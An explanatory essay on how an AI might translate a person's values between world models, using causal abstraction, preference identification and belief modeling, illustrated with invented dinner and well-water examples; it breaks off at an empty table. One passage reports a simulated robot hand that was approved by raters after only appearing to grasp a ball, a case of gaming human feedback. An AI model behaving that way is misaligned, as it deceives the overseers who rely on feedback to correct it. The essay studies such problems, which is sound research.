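# Actual or idealized: which version of a person's world model should an AI use to read their values?

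## What it means to read a person's values through their model of the world

A world model is a person's or an AI's set of beliefs about what exists and what causes what. People use their world models to predict events and choose between actions, and they state their values in terms of the things in those models. A woman who wants her father to eat well, for example, has a rough notion of eating well and rough beliefs about which meals count, some of them false. An AI that helps her may use a far more detailed model, which represents what she calls "a light dinner" in terms of nutrients and metabolic processes. Before the AI can act on her values, its designer needs a way to translate between the two models. The designer also has to decide whether to translate into her current model, a version with its factual mistakes corrected, or the model she would settle on after learning more and thinking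 it over.

Researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want) have approached this question with the mathematics of causal models. The question is also part of an old philosophical dispute over whether a person's good depends on what they want now or on what they would want if they knew more.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the technical side in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. He first observes that people value the real state of things, not their impression of it. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago has had a happy life, and that hope is about the friend even if no news ever comes. Yet the friend's happiness is a latent variable, which a person infers and never directly observes. Trees and cars are latent variables too, since the eye receives only light and the mind infers the tree.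 So the inputs to a person's values are part of that person's own model, and some may not match anything outside it, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

If an AI uses the person's model, it predicts badly wherever that model is bad, but if it uses a better one, it may lose the inputs to the person's values, because the better model may contain no variable for "a light dinner" or "a happy life". Wentworth's problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to define "correspond".

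The difficulty would remain even if people were perfectly rational. Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal reasoner, who updates probabilities correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. That reasoner's behavior depends only on its estimates of the latent variables, so an observer can't infer from its choices how much it values things those choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers. Asking for rankings can also mislead the AI. Suppose it shows a person pictures from several possible worlds. She gives a low rank to the worlds where she notices mass graves, mostly in pictures of news broadcasts, and the AI learns only that she objects to killings that reach the news. Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions works only if she can foresee their consequences, and a premodern thinker could hardly have ranked a proposal for genetic engineering.

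Wentworth does think that many latent variables have real counterparts. A tree is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells an observer something about the next, so even a mind with a very different model could recognize the pattern. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different latent variables. If Alice's variable meets certain conditions, it is a function of any variable of Bob's that accounts for all the dependence between the parts of what they both observe. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every observation, so it often won't apply when one of them has false beliefs and therefore expects to see different things.

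### A model, an intervention and a map

Researchers use structural causal models to define precisely what a translation between models is. A structural causal model consists of variables and a rule for how each variable is determined by its causes. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) formally defines such a model as having four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables that the model explains, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

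They illustrate it with a study of restaurant meals and body mass index (weight relative to height), which adapts well to the present question. Suppose that Ruth orders her father's dinners from restaurants near his flat, and that her model of the matter has three variables: the dish $D$, the calories $Z$ and her father's body mass index $B$. With $E$ for everything else that affects his weight, such as exercise, her rules are

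$$Z = f(D), \qquad B = g(Z, E).$$

An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets the rest of the model respond. Mathematically, it replaces the rule for that variable with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. Ruth intervenes on $D$ if she orders salad for her father regardless of what he would have picked. Noticing that he tends to pick salad is different, because he may pick it in the weeks when he already feels heavy.

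The AI's model of the same dinners is finer. It has the restaurant, the dish, the grams of carbohydrate $C$, fat $F$ and protein $P$, and the body mass index. An abstraction map, usually written $\tau$, is a function that takes each state of this finer model to a state of Ruth's coarser one. Here it ignores the restaurant, copies the dish and the body mass index across, and computes the calories:

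$$Z = 4C + 9F + 4P.$$

A meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate, 30 of fat and 25 of protein has 570 calories, and so does a meal with 95 of carbohydrate, 10 of fat and 25 of protein. The AI can tell the two apart, but in Ruth's model they are the same dinner if the dish has the same name.

### The consistency condition

So far, almost anything counts as a map. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) notes that, strictly speaking, one can align any model with any other. A condition on interventions separates good maps from arbitrary ones. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues formulated it for models that involve chance in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017).

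Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the condition as two routes that have to end in the same place. Both begin with an intervention in the finer model. On one route, the finer model runs its course and the map then translates the outcome into the coarser model. On the other, one first translates the intervention, then carries it out in the coarser model and reads off the result. Write $A$ for the AI's model, $H$ for the human's, $i$ for an intervention in $A$, and $\omega(i)$ for its translation into $H$. Leaving chance aside, and with "Solve" for the state in which all of a model's rules hold at once, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) puts the condition in one line:

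$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(A_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat an equation of this form as the fundamental rule of abstraction, though they report that researchers have not agreed on which of several related versions suits which situation.

For Ruth, the condition implies that two dinners with the same dish name and 570 calories each must leave her father at the same weight, other things equal. If the one higher in carbohydrate makes him fatter, no rule $g$ from calories to weight can be right for both. Medicine had a similar problem with total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. When researchers put patients on diets that changed it, some experiments found that higher cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease, and others found that it lowered the risk. Rubenstein and colleagues report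 the scientific consensus that total cholesterol adds together a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so the total cannot serve as a single causal variable.

Whether two models meet the condition also depends on which interventions are considered. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either of two advertisements. A coarse model with one vote total per group meets the condition if the advertisements are the only things anyone can change. An intervention that flips a single voter has no obvious counterpart in that model. Beckers and Halpern also object that the 2017 definition lets the modeler choose the translation of interventions, $\omega$, separately from the map, which can hide real differences between the models. In their stricter versions,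 the map determines $\omega$. A designer who wants an AI to act in a person's world therefore has to list the actions on which the two models must agree, and an AI can usually take more actions than the person ever thought about.

### From the map to the AI's utility

Given a map, the transfer of values takes one line. For a state $x$ of the AI's model,

$$U_{\mathrm{AI}}(x) = U_{\mathrm{person}}(\tau(x)).$$

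The AI uses its own model to predict a state, translates that state into the person's terms, and assigns it the utility the person gives the translation.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed this rule for an earlier form of the problem, in which the agent's own model changes and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four places and then learns that there are five. He searched by computer for the map under which each model best simulated the other, and the transferred goal gave full utility to the new right end and none to the other places. De Blanc could write down both models in full, which nobody can do for a person.

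The transfer rule makes some of Ruth's mistakes harmless. If she cares only about her father's body mass index, and $B$ plainly refers to the same thing in both models, then the AI forecasts $B$ using its own model, and her theories about food don't affect the forecast. Most wants are less clear-cut. Ruth asks for light dinners, and after years of doing so she may value lightness partly for its own sake. A designer who tries to learn her values from her past orders will find many salads, which fit a love of salad about as well as a wish for a thinner father. The designer also has to find the map between the two models. If they do this by looking for the translation that makes the models agree, Ruth's errors will influence the result.

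### Why an error forces a choice

Suppose Ruth believes that salad is light, so in her model $f(\text{salad})$ is 300 calories. The salads in her father's neighborhood come with cheese and a lot of dressing, and contain 20 grams of carbohydrate, 50 of fat and 20 of protein. For the intervention of ordering one, applying the AI's model and then the map gives 610 calories. Applying the map and then Ruth's model gives 300, so the condition fails.

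Rubenstein and colleagues remark that fixing any two of the fine model, the map and the coarse model limits what the third can be if they are to be consistent. The AI's model is the best available account of the facts, so presumably it stays, which leaves the map and Ruth's model to adjust. The designer can change the map so that "calories" stands for something that really is low in these salads, such as the amount of bread and meat on the plate. Her rule for salad then holds, but her word no longer refers to energy. Or the designer can keep the word tied to energy and change the rule to 610, in which case the model is no longer quite the one she holds. The designer can also leave both alone and accept some misfit, the gap between what her model predicts after an intervention and what the finer model, read through the map, predicts. Mossé and colleagues note that researchers have several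 ways to relax the consistency condition. But tolerating misfit means deciding which of her errors to overlook, and 310 calories is a large error for one dinner.

Changing the map may look like cheating, and a search for the best fit would change it whenever that improved the fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, maps were fitted between untrained language models with random weights and an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. The match under interventions reached 100%. The theorem is about neural networks, so it does not apply directly to Ruth's beliefs about dinner, but the danger is the same, because a map with enough freedom can hide every error.

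So the designer has to decide, on grounds other than fit, which thing in the world each of the person's variables refers to. "Calories" refers to the energy in the food, for example, and "weight" to what the scale reads. A false causal belief about these variables then breaks the condition for some intervention, and the model needs a repair, which can be small or large. Ruth's mistake about salad takes one new number to repair. But if a patient wants low total cholesterol for the sake of his heart, no rule for that variable will make his model correct, and the designer has to split the variable in two.

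### Three targets for the map

The actual model is the world model the person holds now, including its errors. A designer who targets it looks for the map that best fits Ruth's concepts as she uses them and the causal rules she accepts. If she asks for a light dinner, the AI orders the salad, because in her current model a salad is a light dinner.

The corrected model is the actual model with the factual errors removed and nothing else deliberately changed. Ruth keeps her three variables and her utility function, but $f(\text{salad})$ becomes 610. The AI might now order soup instead, and may have to explain why. The definition includes "deliberately" because some corrections change more than a number. Correcting the cholesterol patient's error also removes a concept, and part of what he wanted was stated in terms of that concept.

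The reflectively endorsed model is the one the person would accept after some specified process of learning and reflection, and it includes their concepts and values as well as their factual beliefs. After a year of reading about nutrition and some long talks with her father, Ruth might stop thinking in calories and decide that, at his age, she cares less about his weight than about whether he enjoys his dinner. An idealization procedure is the set of steps that leads from the actual model to a corrected or reflectively endorsed one. To use the reflectively endorsed model, the designer has to specify in advance what Ruth would read, whom she would talk to and how long she would have, since a different process might leave her with a different model.

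## Finding out which model the person holds

All three targets start from the actual model. A designer can't take the errors out of Ruth's beliefs about food, or guess what she would think after a year of reading, without some idea of what she believes today. The evidence is what she chooses, does and says, all of which reflects both her beliefs and her wishes. Whether she orders salad for her father depends on how heavy she wants him to be and on what she thinks salad does to his weight.

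### What a full set of preferences would reveal

With enough evidence of the right kind, an observer could separate a person's causal model from her values. Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove in *Subjective Causality* that her preferences between interventions can determine both. She ranks actions that set variables, such as making tonight's dish a salad, and conditional actions, such as ordering pasta if her father has exercised and salad if he hasn't.

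The proof depends on what her indifference reveals. Suppose Ruth compares ordering a salad with ordering a salad and also setting its calories to 300 by some miracle of catering. If she doesn't care which happens, the natural explanation is that she expects 300 calories from a salad anyway. Write $\mathrm{do}[\ldots]$ for an intervention, $\sim$ for indifference and $a$ for a complete description of the starting situation. The test is whether

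$$\text{if } a \text{ then } \mathrm{do}[D \leftarrow \text{salad},\ Z \leftarrow 300] \;\sim\; \text{if } a \text{ then } \mathrm{do}[D \leftarrow \text{salad}].$$

Enough comparisons of this sort reveal Ruth's whole rule $f$ from dishes to calories, and others reveal her rule $g$ for weight. The theorem doesn't require her beliefs to be true, so the recovered rules include her errors, such as 300 calories where the true figure is 610.

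It does require her preferences to satisfy five axioms. One is a consistency condition on rankings that lets her preferences take the form of expected utility. Another requires her to be certain of the equations, so she may be unsure whether her father exercised, but not about what salad does. The rest require that every intervention has a definite result, that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, and that causes never form a loop. Her preferences satisfy all five if and only if there is a causal model, a probability distribution over the background variables and a utility function under which she always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. Earlier, Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gave axioms under which preferences determine a unique graph of causes and effects. That graph alone would not reveal Ruth's mistake, because she is right that the dish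 affects the calories but has an equation wrong. Halpern and Piermont recover the equations as well.

The recovered model is unique only if exactly one value passes the indifference test for each intervention. If Ruth doesn't care whether dinner arrives in a paper box or a plastic one, both pass, and her preferences can't show which she expects. A person's preferences don't reveal her beliefs about anything that makes no difference to what she cares about, much as the choices of Wentworth's ideal reasoner didn't reveal its values where those choices had no effect.

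No designer will ever have the data for this; one who wants to help Ruth has something more like two years of takeaway receipts. If Ruth's model has five dishes, ten levels of calories, ten of body mass index and three of everything else, it has 1,500 complete states. In each state, an action can set or leave alone each of the first three variables, which makes 726 possibilities. That gives $726^{1500}$ different conditional actions, a number with more than 4,000 digits, and the theorem assumes that Ruth has a preference between any two of them. Many are choices nobody could face, such as fixing a salad's calories without changing its ingredients. The modeler also has to know the list of variables in advance, and the result covers only single decisions, not plans with several steps. Halpern and Piermont offer it partly as a benchmark of rationality and as a way to test whether someone's choices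 fit any causal model at all.

### Why behavior fits too many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how far such methods can get with a person who makes mistakes. They divide the person into a reward function $R$, which scores situations and actions, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner includes everything between wanting and doing, so a false belief about salad belongs there. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, then an explanation of her behavior is any pair with

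$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an AI that knows the person's policy $\pi$ and the environment perfectly learns nothing about the reward function $R$, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs $\pi$. They also use an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

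The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Every explanation has to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself, and some absurd ones are hardly any longer. On one of these, Ruth wants nothing and just happens to act this way. On another, she wants to perform exactly the acts that she performs, each for its own sake. Simplicity also fails to tell an explanation from its mirror image:

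- Ruth wants her father thinner and picks the dish that she thinks serves this best.
- Ruth wants her father fatter and picks the dish that she thinks serves this worst.

Both predict the same receipts. In general, if we define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then $-p(-R) = p(R)$. The second program is only a couple of minus signs longer.

Given a reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are provably among the simplest, and mirror images are provably about equal in length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. As support, they point to the amount of detail in human biases and the long record of failed attempts to find a simple theory of them. The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because an AI that can't tell $R$ from $-R$ can't safely act on either.

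Nobody who knew Ruth would take the second explanation seriously. People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that to do this, people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. Observation alone can't supply these "normative assumptions", as they call them. The assumption that people mostly choose what they think will get them what they want seems modest. Halpern and Piermont rely on it when they take Ruth to prefer higher expected utility, since a Ruth who minimized the negative of that utility would have identical preferences.

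That assumption rules out the mirror image, but a similar problem remains because her beliefs could be reversed instead. Ruth may have chosen salad for her father because she wants him thinner and believes salad is light, or because she wants him fatter and believes it is heavy. If the soup on the same menu has fewer calories than the salad, an AI that assumes her beliefs are true will conclude that she is trying to fatten him. To avoid this, the designer needs a second assumption about which false or partial beliefs people are likely to have.

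### Inferring the construal together with the reward

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) assume that people plan almost optimally, but within a construal, the simplified version of a situation that a person uses for one decision. People simplify because their attention is limited.

A standard learner watches a path $\zeta$, which is a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. It assumes that the person plans with the true transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and it asks which rewards make the path likely. Rane and colleagues replace $T$ with an unknown construal $\tilde{T}$ and infer both:

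$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_t \pi^{\beta}_{(R,\tilde{T})}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The learner starts with a list of candidate pairs and a prior probability $P(R, \tilde{T})$ for each. For every pair, it computes $\pi^{\beta}$, the behavior of someone who wants $R$, believes $\tilde{T}$ and acts with an amount of randomness set by $\beta$. It multiplies together the probabilities of the observed steps under this behavior, weights the product by the prior, and rescales the results so that they sum to one across all pairs. To get the probability of a reward, it adds up the probabilities of the pairs that share that reward.

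In their example, a woman called Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is sometimes in a courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings. If she doesn't realize that she can walk through them, she goes to the restaurant. Suppose an observer follows her through three towns, and she can reach the bakery from the street only in the first. She goes to the bakery in that town and to the restaurant in the other two.

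A made-up example shows how the inference works. Suppose that 95% of the time, Alice goes to her favorite of the places she thinks she can reach, and that all the candidate pairs are equally likely at first. If she prefers the bakery and overlooks the shortcuts, her three visits have probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$. If she prefers the bakery and knows the shortcuts, the probability is $0.95 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.002$. If she prefers the restaurant, the probability is $0.05 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.045$, whether or not she knows the shortcuts. The joint learner therefore gives the bakery a probability of about 90%. A learner that assumes she knows every shortcut compares only 0.002 with 0.045, so it gives the restaurant a probability of 95%.

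Without the evidence from the first town, a preference for the restaurant explains Alice's visits just as well as an overlooked shortcut does, and the joint learner's probability for the bakery falls to about a third. Joint inference needs at least one situation in which the person's gap in knowledge makes no difference, and Ruth's receipts may not include one.

Rane and colleagues ran the comparison on three small grids, with blocks for buildings and lighter squares, called notches, for the ways through. They simulated four walkers, one for each combination of preferred goal and whether the walker used or ignored the notches. When the walkers used the notches, the two learners did about equally well. One walker preferred the enclosed goal but ignored the notches, and reached that goal in only one of the three grids. The joint learner still inferred this walker's preference correctly, while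 the reward-only learner inferred the wrong one with confidence.

They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether she realized that she could walk through notches. For the two walkers who used the notches, 99% and 98% of participants inferred the preference correctly. For the walker who ignored the notches and preferred the easily reached goal, 98% did. For the hard case, 70% did, which is well above guessing, but the other 30 people made the reward-only learner's mistake. Human answers correlated with the joint learner's at 0.970 and with the reward-only learner's at 0.757. Each correlation is over only four points, one per walker, so the hard case can account for most of the difference.

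The study doesn't show that people would make the needed assumptions on their own, because the instructions supplied them. They gave participants the normative assumption, that each walker would always pick her preferred goal if she thought it accessible, and the possible construals, that some walkers might not be paying attention to notches. The researchers also wrote the joint learner's possible construals by hand. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple construal model would be insufficient in real settings, where people could notice or miss countless more features.

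They also offer a theoretical reason to model construals. It is an upper bound, taken from earlier work, on the gap in performance on the true task between a policy learned with construals and one learned without them:

$$\text{gap} \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma\, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, and $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty. The last term measures the worst mismatch between the true dynamics and the construed ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.2, the bound is 18. With that discount and maximum reward, total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so the totals for two policies can't differ by more than 20. Once the mismatch passes about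 0.22, the bound exceeds 20 and adds no information.

Someone who mistakes an open passage for a wall has a mismatch of 2, the maximum, because she expects to stay put where she would certainly have moved. The bound for her is 180. The bound for a mistake of that size exceeds the largest possible gap at any discount above 0.5. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, but it can be tight only when the mismatch is small. The bound indicates that ignoring construals could be disastrous, but it is almost no help in estimating how bad the results will usually be. The hard case on the grids is better evidence, though it is only one case.

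### Simplifications and errors

A person can ignore a notch for two reasons. One person knows that the lighter squares are open but doesn't bother to think about them, while another believes that they are walls. Both can take the same path through the grid, and the construal "does not understand notches" covers both. Rane and colleagues motivate their method with the first kind of person, who ignores details to save attention. Yet most of their everyday examples are of the second kind, such as people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, or a surgeon who doesn't realize that a tool is still inside the patient.

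A simplification is a difference between the construal and the person's fuller beliefs, while an error is a difference between those fuller beliefs and the world. Ruth is simplifying if she knows that the local salads come with cheese and a lot of dressing, but on a busy evening thinks only "salad, light". She is in error if she has never noticed the dressing or thinks it has no calories. In both cases, tonight's construal has the salad at 300 calories.

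Some simplifications are harmless. Ruth's model leaves out the restaurant, but if the same dish has the same effect wherever it comes from, her model still meets the consistency condition. Other simplifications create misfit just as an error does, so the designer can't tell from the size of a misfit whether a simplification or an error caused it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If Ruth has only simplified, the AI can use what she already believes, and a reminder about the cheese would probably be enough for her to accept the soup. If she is wrong, the AI has to tell her something new or act on facts she doesn't accept, and then the designer has to choose between her actual model and a corrected one.

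One way to tell whether a person is simplifying or has a false belief is to raise the stakes. Suppose a doctor warns Ruth that her father must lose weight. If she has been simplifying, she has a reason to think harder and may switch to soup. If she believes that salad is light, she will order more salad. This test can mislead, because people can also get stuck in a construal after it stops serving them. Researchers first developed mazes with blocks and notches to study that rigidity. Asking her is quicker. If she answers "yes, I know about the dressing", she was simplifying.

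### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers also learn what people want by asking them to rate an AI's behavior, and a rating depends on what the rater thinks the AI did. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as feedback on the behavior the evaluator believed she saw. An AI that accounted for her mistake would learn that grasping is good, without learning to favor holding the hand in front of the ball.

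Their theory describes behavior by its features, the higher-level properties that the evaluator cares about. A trajectory $\xi$ is a full record of what the AI did, and $\lambda(\xi)$ lists how strongly each feature is really present in it. The evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a video, and $\epsilon(o)$ lists how strongly she believes each feature to be present. With a list $r$ of how much she values each feature, the true value of the behavior and the feedback she gives are

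$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), r \rangle, \qquad G_O(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), r \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean "multiply each feature's strength by its value and add up". The same $r$ appears in both equations, so the AI can work back from feedback to $r$ and then forward to the true value. The function $\lambda$ does much the same job as the abstraction map $\tau$, because it restates a detailed record in the evaluator's terms. And since $G$ uses the real strengths of the features, the theory already assumes that she would want her mistakes about the AI's behavior put right.

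The main result describes the ambiguity that remains after feedback. Some changes to $r$ may leave all the feedback unchanged, and the ambiguity is the set of differences they make to the true values of trajectories. It vanishes if, for every possible trajectory, the real feature list is a weighted sum of lists, each of which the evaluator believes in for some observation. Roughly, she can miss some flaws, but she has to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes.

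Lang and Forré give an example, used here with invented scores, in which an evaluator rates code on four features: security vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One block of code is valid but has a vulnerability that she misses, so its features are $(1,0,0,1)$ but she believes they are $(0,0,0,1)$. If she sees no vulnerability in any other block, her ratings fit any attitude to vulnerabilities, and an AI could conclude that she likes them. If she does spot one in another valid block, she might rate that block −3 and the first block 2. The 2 is her value for validity, so a vulnerability must be worth −5 to her. The AI can then correct her rating of the first block to −3, although she still hasn't seen the flaw.

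The inference works because the AI knows exactly what she believed about each block. The theory takes as given the list of features, both functions $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and numerical ratings, and it assumes that her values add up across features. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a full list of a person's features, so they weaken the requirement. A different belief model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the correct model allows, provided that it leaves no ambiguity about those values.

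They suggest building such a model from a large neural network, using its internal activity as the features. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, a developer might prompt the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and the paper has no experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also still applies, since a detailed account of what the evaluator believes is a large assumption that can't be confirmed from her ratings. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" can represent any true values and any feedback, but a designer who knew how much goodness each trajectory contains would have nothing left to infer.

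### Which model is the actual one

These methods recover different things, which may disagree. Joint inference from one evening's order recovers a construal, the ideal ranking of interventions yields beliefs that govern every choice Ruth could make, and an interview yields what she says. When she phones the restaurant, she treats salad as light. When a friend asks what was in it, she remembers the cheese and admits it was probably quite heavy. In a health survey the next week, she ticks the box that says salads are low in calories.

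The construal is the best guide to what she will do tonight. But people form a construal for one decision, and an AI that took it for her whole model would treat every lapse of attention as a belief. It would also have to work out her model again tomorrow, when she is choosing a birthday cake and thinking about other things.

What Ruth says can reveal beliefs that her choices never do, such as which kind of box she expects. But it is less stable than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. These findings suggest that a single answer is poor evidence of a settled view, though they concern values and rationality and so don't show that Ruth's beliefs about salad are equally changeable.

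That leaves the fuller beliefs that she can recall, which are the best candidate for her actual model. A construal is a simplified version of these beliefs. They also stay much the same from one decision to the next, which an AI needs in order to act for her in situations she hasn't faced. Her choices and answers are then evidence about these beliefs.

It is hard to say where recalling ends and reasoning begins. Suppose Ruth knows roughly how much cheese and dressing the salad contains and how many calories each has, but has never added them up. If her actual model includes everything that follows from what she knows, it already puts the salad at 610 calories, and the designer has idealized her model without meaning to. It seems better to count only what she can bring to mind when asked a question that contains no new facts, such as "What comes in the salad?", and to treat the addition as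 a first step in correcting her model. Her actual model then still puts the salad at 300 calories, even though she remembers the cheese and dressing that should have raised the figure.

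## Fitting the map and reading its errors

Once the designer has the person's actual model, including its false beliefs, they need to find the abstraction map that connects it to the AI's finer model. The gap between the two models depends on this map as well as on the person's beliefs. If the designer misunderstands what one of the person's words refers to, they may see an error she hasn't made or miss one she has.

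### An invented example: Edith's well

Edith draws her drinking water from a well. The water has germs in it and nothing added. Anyone who drinks water with germs has a 0.30 chance of falling ill, and without germs the chance is 0.02. An AI that manages her water supply knows these figures and has three options:

- leave the water as it is
- chlorinate it, which kills the germs but adds a chemical
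- filter it, which removes the germs and adds nothing

Edith has never thought about germs. She thinks about whether water is pure, and she takes it to be pure when it has nothing added. She believes that the risk of illness is 0.05 if the water is pure and 0.30 if it isn't. She gives 10 points to health and 3 to purity, and she takes off 2 if the AI uses the filter, which is noisy. Write $r$ for the risk of illness, $P$ for purity (1 if the water is pure, 0 if not) and $F$ for filtering (1 if the AI filters, 0 if not). Her expected utility is then

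$$U = 10(1 - r) + 3P - 2F.$$

In her own model, leaving the water alone scores $9.5 + 3 = 12.5$. She sees chlorinated water as impure and risky, so it scores 7.0. She sees filtered water as just as good as untouched water except for the noise, so it scores 10.5.

The AI should predict illness with its own figures, since illness is the same thing in both models. Purity is harder because the AI's model has no such variable, so the designer has to define it in terms of germs and additives, which the model does have. "Pure" could mean that the water has no additives or that it has no germs. The designer might also decide that Edith wanted purity only for the sake of health, and drop the 3 points.

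| How the AI scores the options | Leave | Chlorinate | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith's model throughout | 12.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| True risks, "pure" means nothing added | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| True risks, "pure" means no germs | 7.0 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| True risks, purity dropped as a mere means | 7.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

An AI that uses Edith's model throughout leaves the water alone. Given the true risks, it filters if "pure" means nothing added and chlorinates if "pure" means no germs. It also chlorinates if the designer drops purity, because nothing then offsets the filter's noise. The last three rows use the same facts about germs and illness, and differ only in what Edith means by "pure" and whether she values purity for its own sake.

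### Choosing the map by best fit

A natural way to choose between the two meanings is to see which one makes Edith's beliefs fit the facts better. For each meaning, the designer works out whether the water counts as pure, looks up the risk Edith attaches to water of that kind, and compares it with the true risk.

Suppose that "pure" means nothing added. The untouched water is then pure, so Edith's figure is 0.05 where the truth is 0.30. Chlorinated water is impure, so her figure is 0.30 where the truth is 0.02. If "pure" means no germs, the untouched water is impure and her figure of 0.30 is exactly right. These are the errors for all three options:

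| Reading of "pure" | Leave | Chlorinate | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| No germs | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The no-germs reading fits better for every option except filtering, where the readings tie, so it wins unless the designer puts all the weight on filtering. A designer who goes by fit will therefore conclude that Edith has nearly true beliefs about germs, which she calls impurity, and the AI will chlorinate her water. The record will then omit her mistake about untouched water, along with any wish she had, for its own sake, to have nothing added to it.

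This comparison treats Edith's statement that water is pure when it has nothing added as a loose remark about a word, which the map may contradict. The designer could instead treat it as a rule in her model, so that additives determine purity and purity determines risk. The designer would then test the whole chain, starting from what the AI does to the water. Edith would expect a risk of 0.05 from the untouched well whatever "pure" refers to, and the errors in risk would be 0.25, 0.28 and 0.03 under both readings. The nothing-added reading would fit better, because Edith expects the untouched water to be pure and the chlorinated water to be impure, and under the no-germs reading she is wrong about both.

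Both tests compare predictions after interventions. The first sets purity directly, while the second sets the treatment and calculates purity from Edith's model. The designer's choice of test determines whether a search for the best fit hides her mistake, and that choice depends on whether her statement about additives is a definition or a belief. People rarely say which of their statements are definitions and which are beliefs.

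### Measuring misfit

Real cases have more than three options, so the designer needs a way to combine the errors into one number. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extend the exact consistency condition to models that are only roughly right. They begin with a distance $d$ between states of the coarser model. For the AI's model $A$ and the person's model $H$, the misfit is

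$$\min_{\tau_U}\; \max_{i,\,u}\; d\Big(\tau\big(A_i(u)\big),\; H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau_U(u)\big)\Big).$$

Here $u$ is a background situation, $\tau_U$ translates such situations into the person's terms, and $A_i(u)$ is the state that results from intervention $i$ in the AI's model. The two terms inside the distance are the end points of the two routes that the consistency condition compares. The maximum is the worst disagreement. The minimum lets the designer translate background situations in whatever way makes the models agree best. If the result is at most $\alpha$, the person's model is an approximate abstraction of the AI's model to within $\alpha$. When the designer sets purity directly and measures distance as the difference in risk, Edith's model is within 0.03 on the no-germs reading and within 0.28 on the nothing-added reading.

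The worst case is a harsh standard, and Beckers and colleagues offer gentler ones for models that involve chance. One averages the error over background situations for each intervention, then takes the largest average. Another uses the probability of an error of at least some size $\beta$, which suits someone who can accept small errors but badly wants to avoid a large one. Beckers and colleagues think approximate agreement is normal in science. The ideal gas law, for instance, is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful for controlling them. An error of 0.03 in Edith's figures is therefore no reason to doubt that the map is right.

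They leave the choice of distance open, because it depends on what the user cares about. In their example, a researcher who has no interest in height can give errors about height a weight of zero. For Edith, the designer has to decide how an error about purity compares with an error about illness. One option is to measure both in her own utility points. The misfit for each option is then the difference between her score in the first row of the larger table and the AI's score in the row for the chosen reading:

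| Reading of "pure" | Leave | Chlorinate | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
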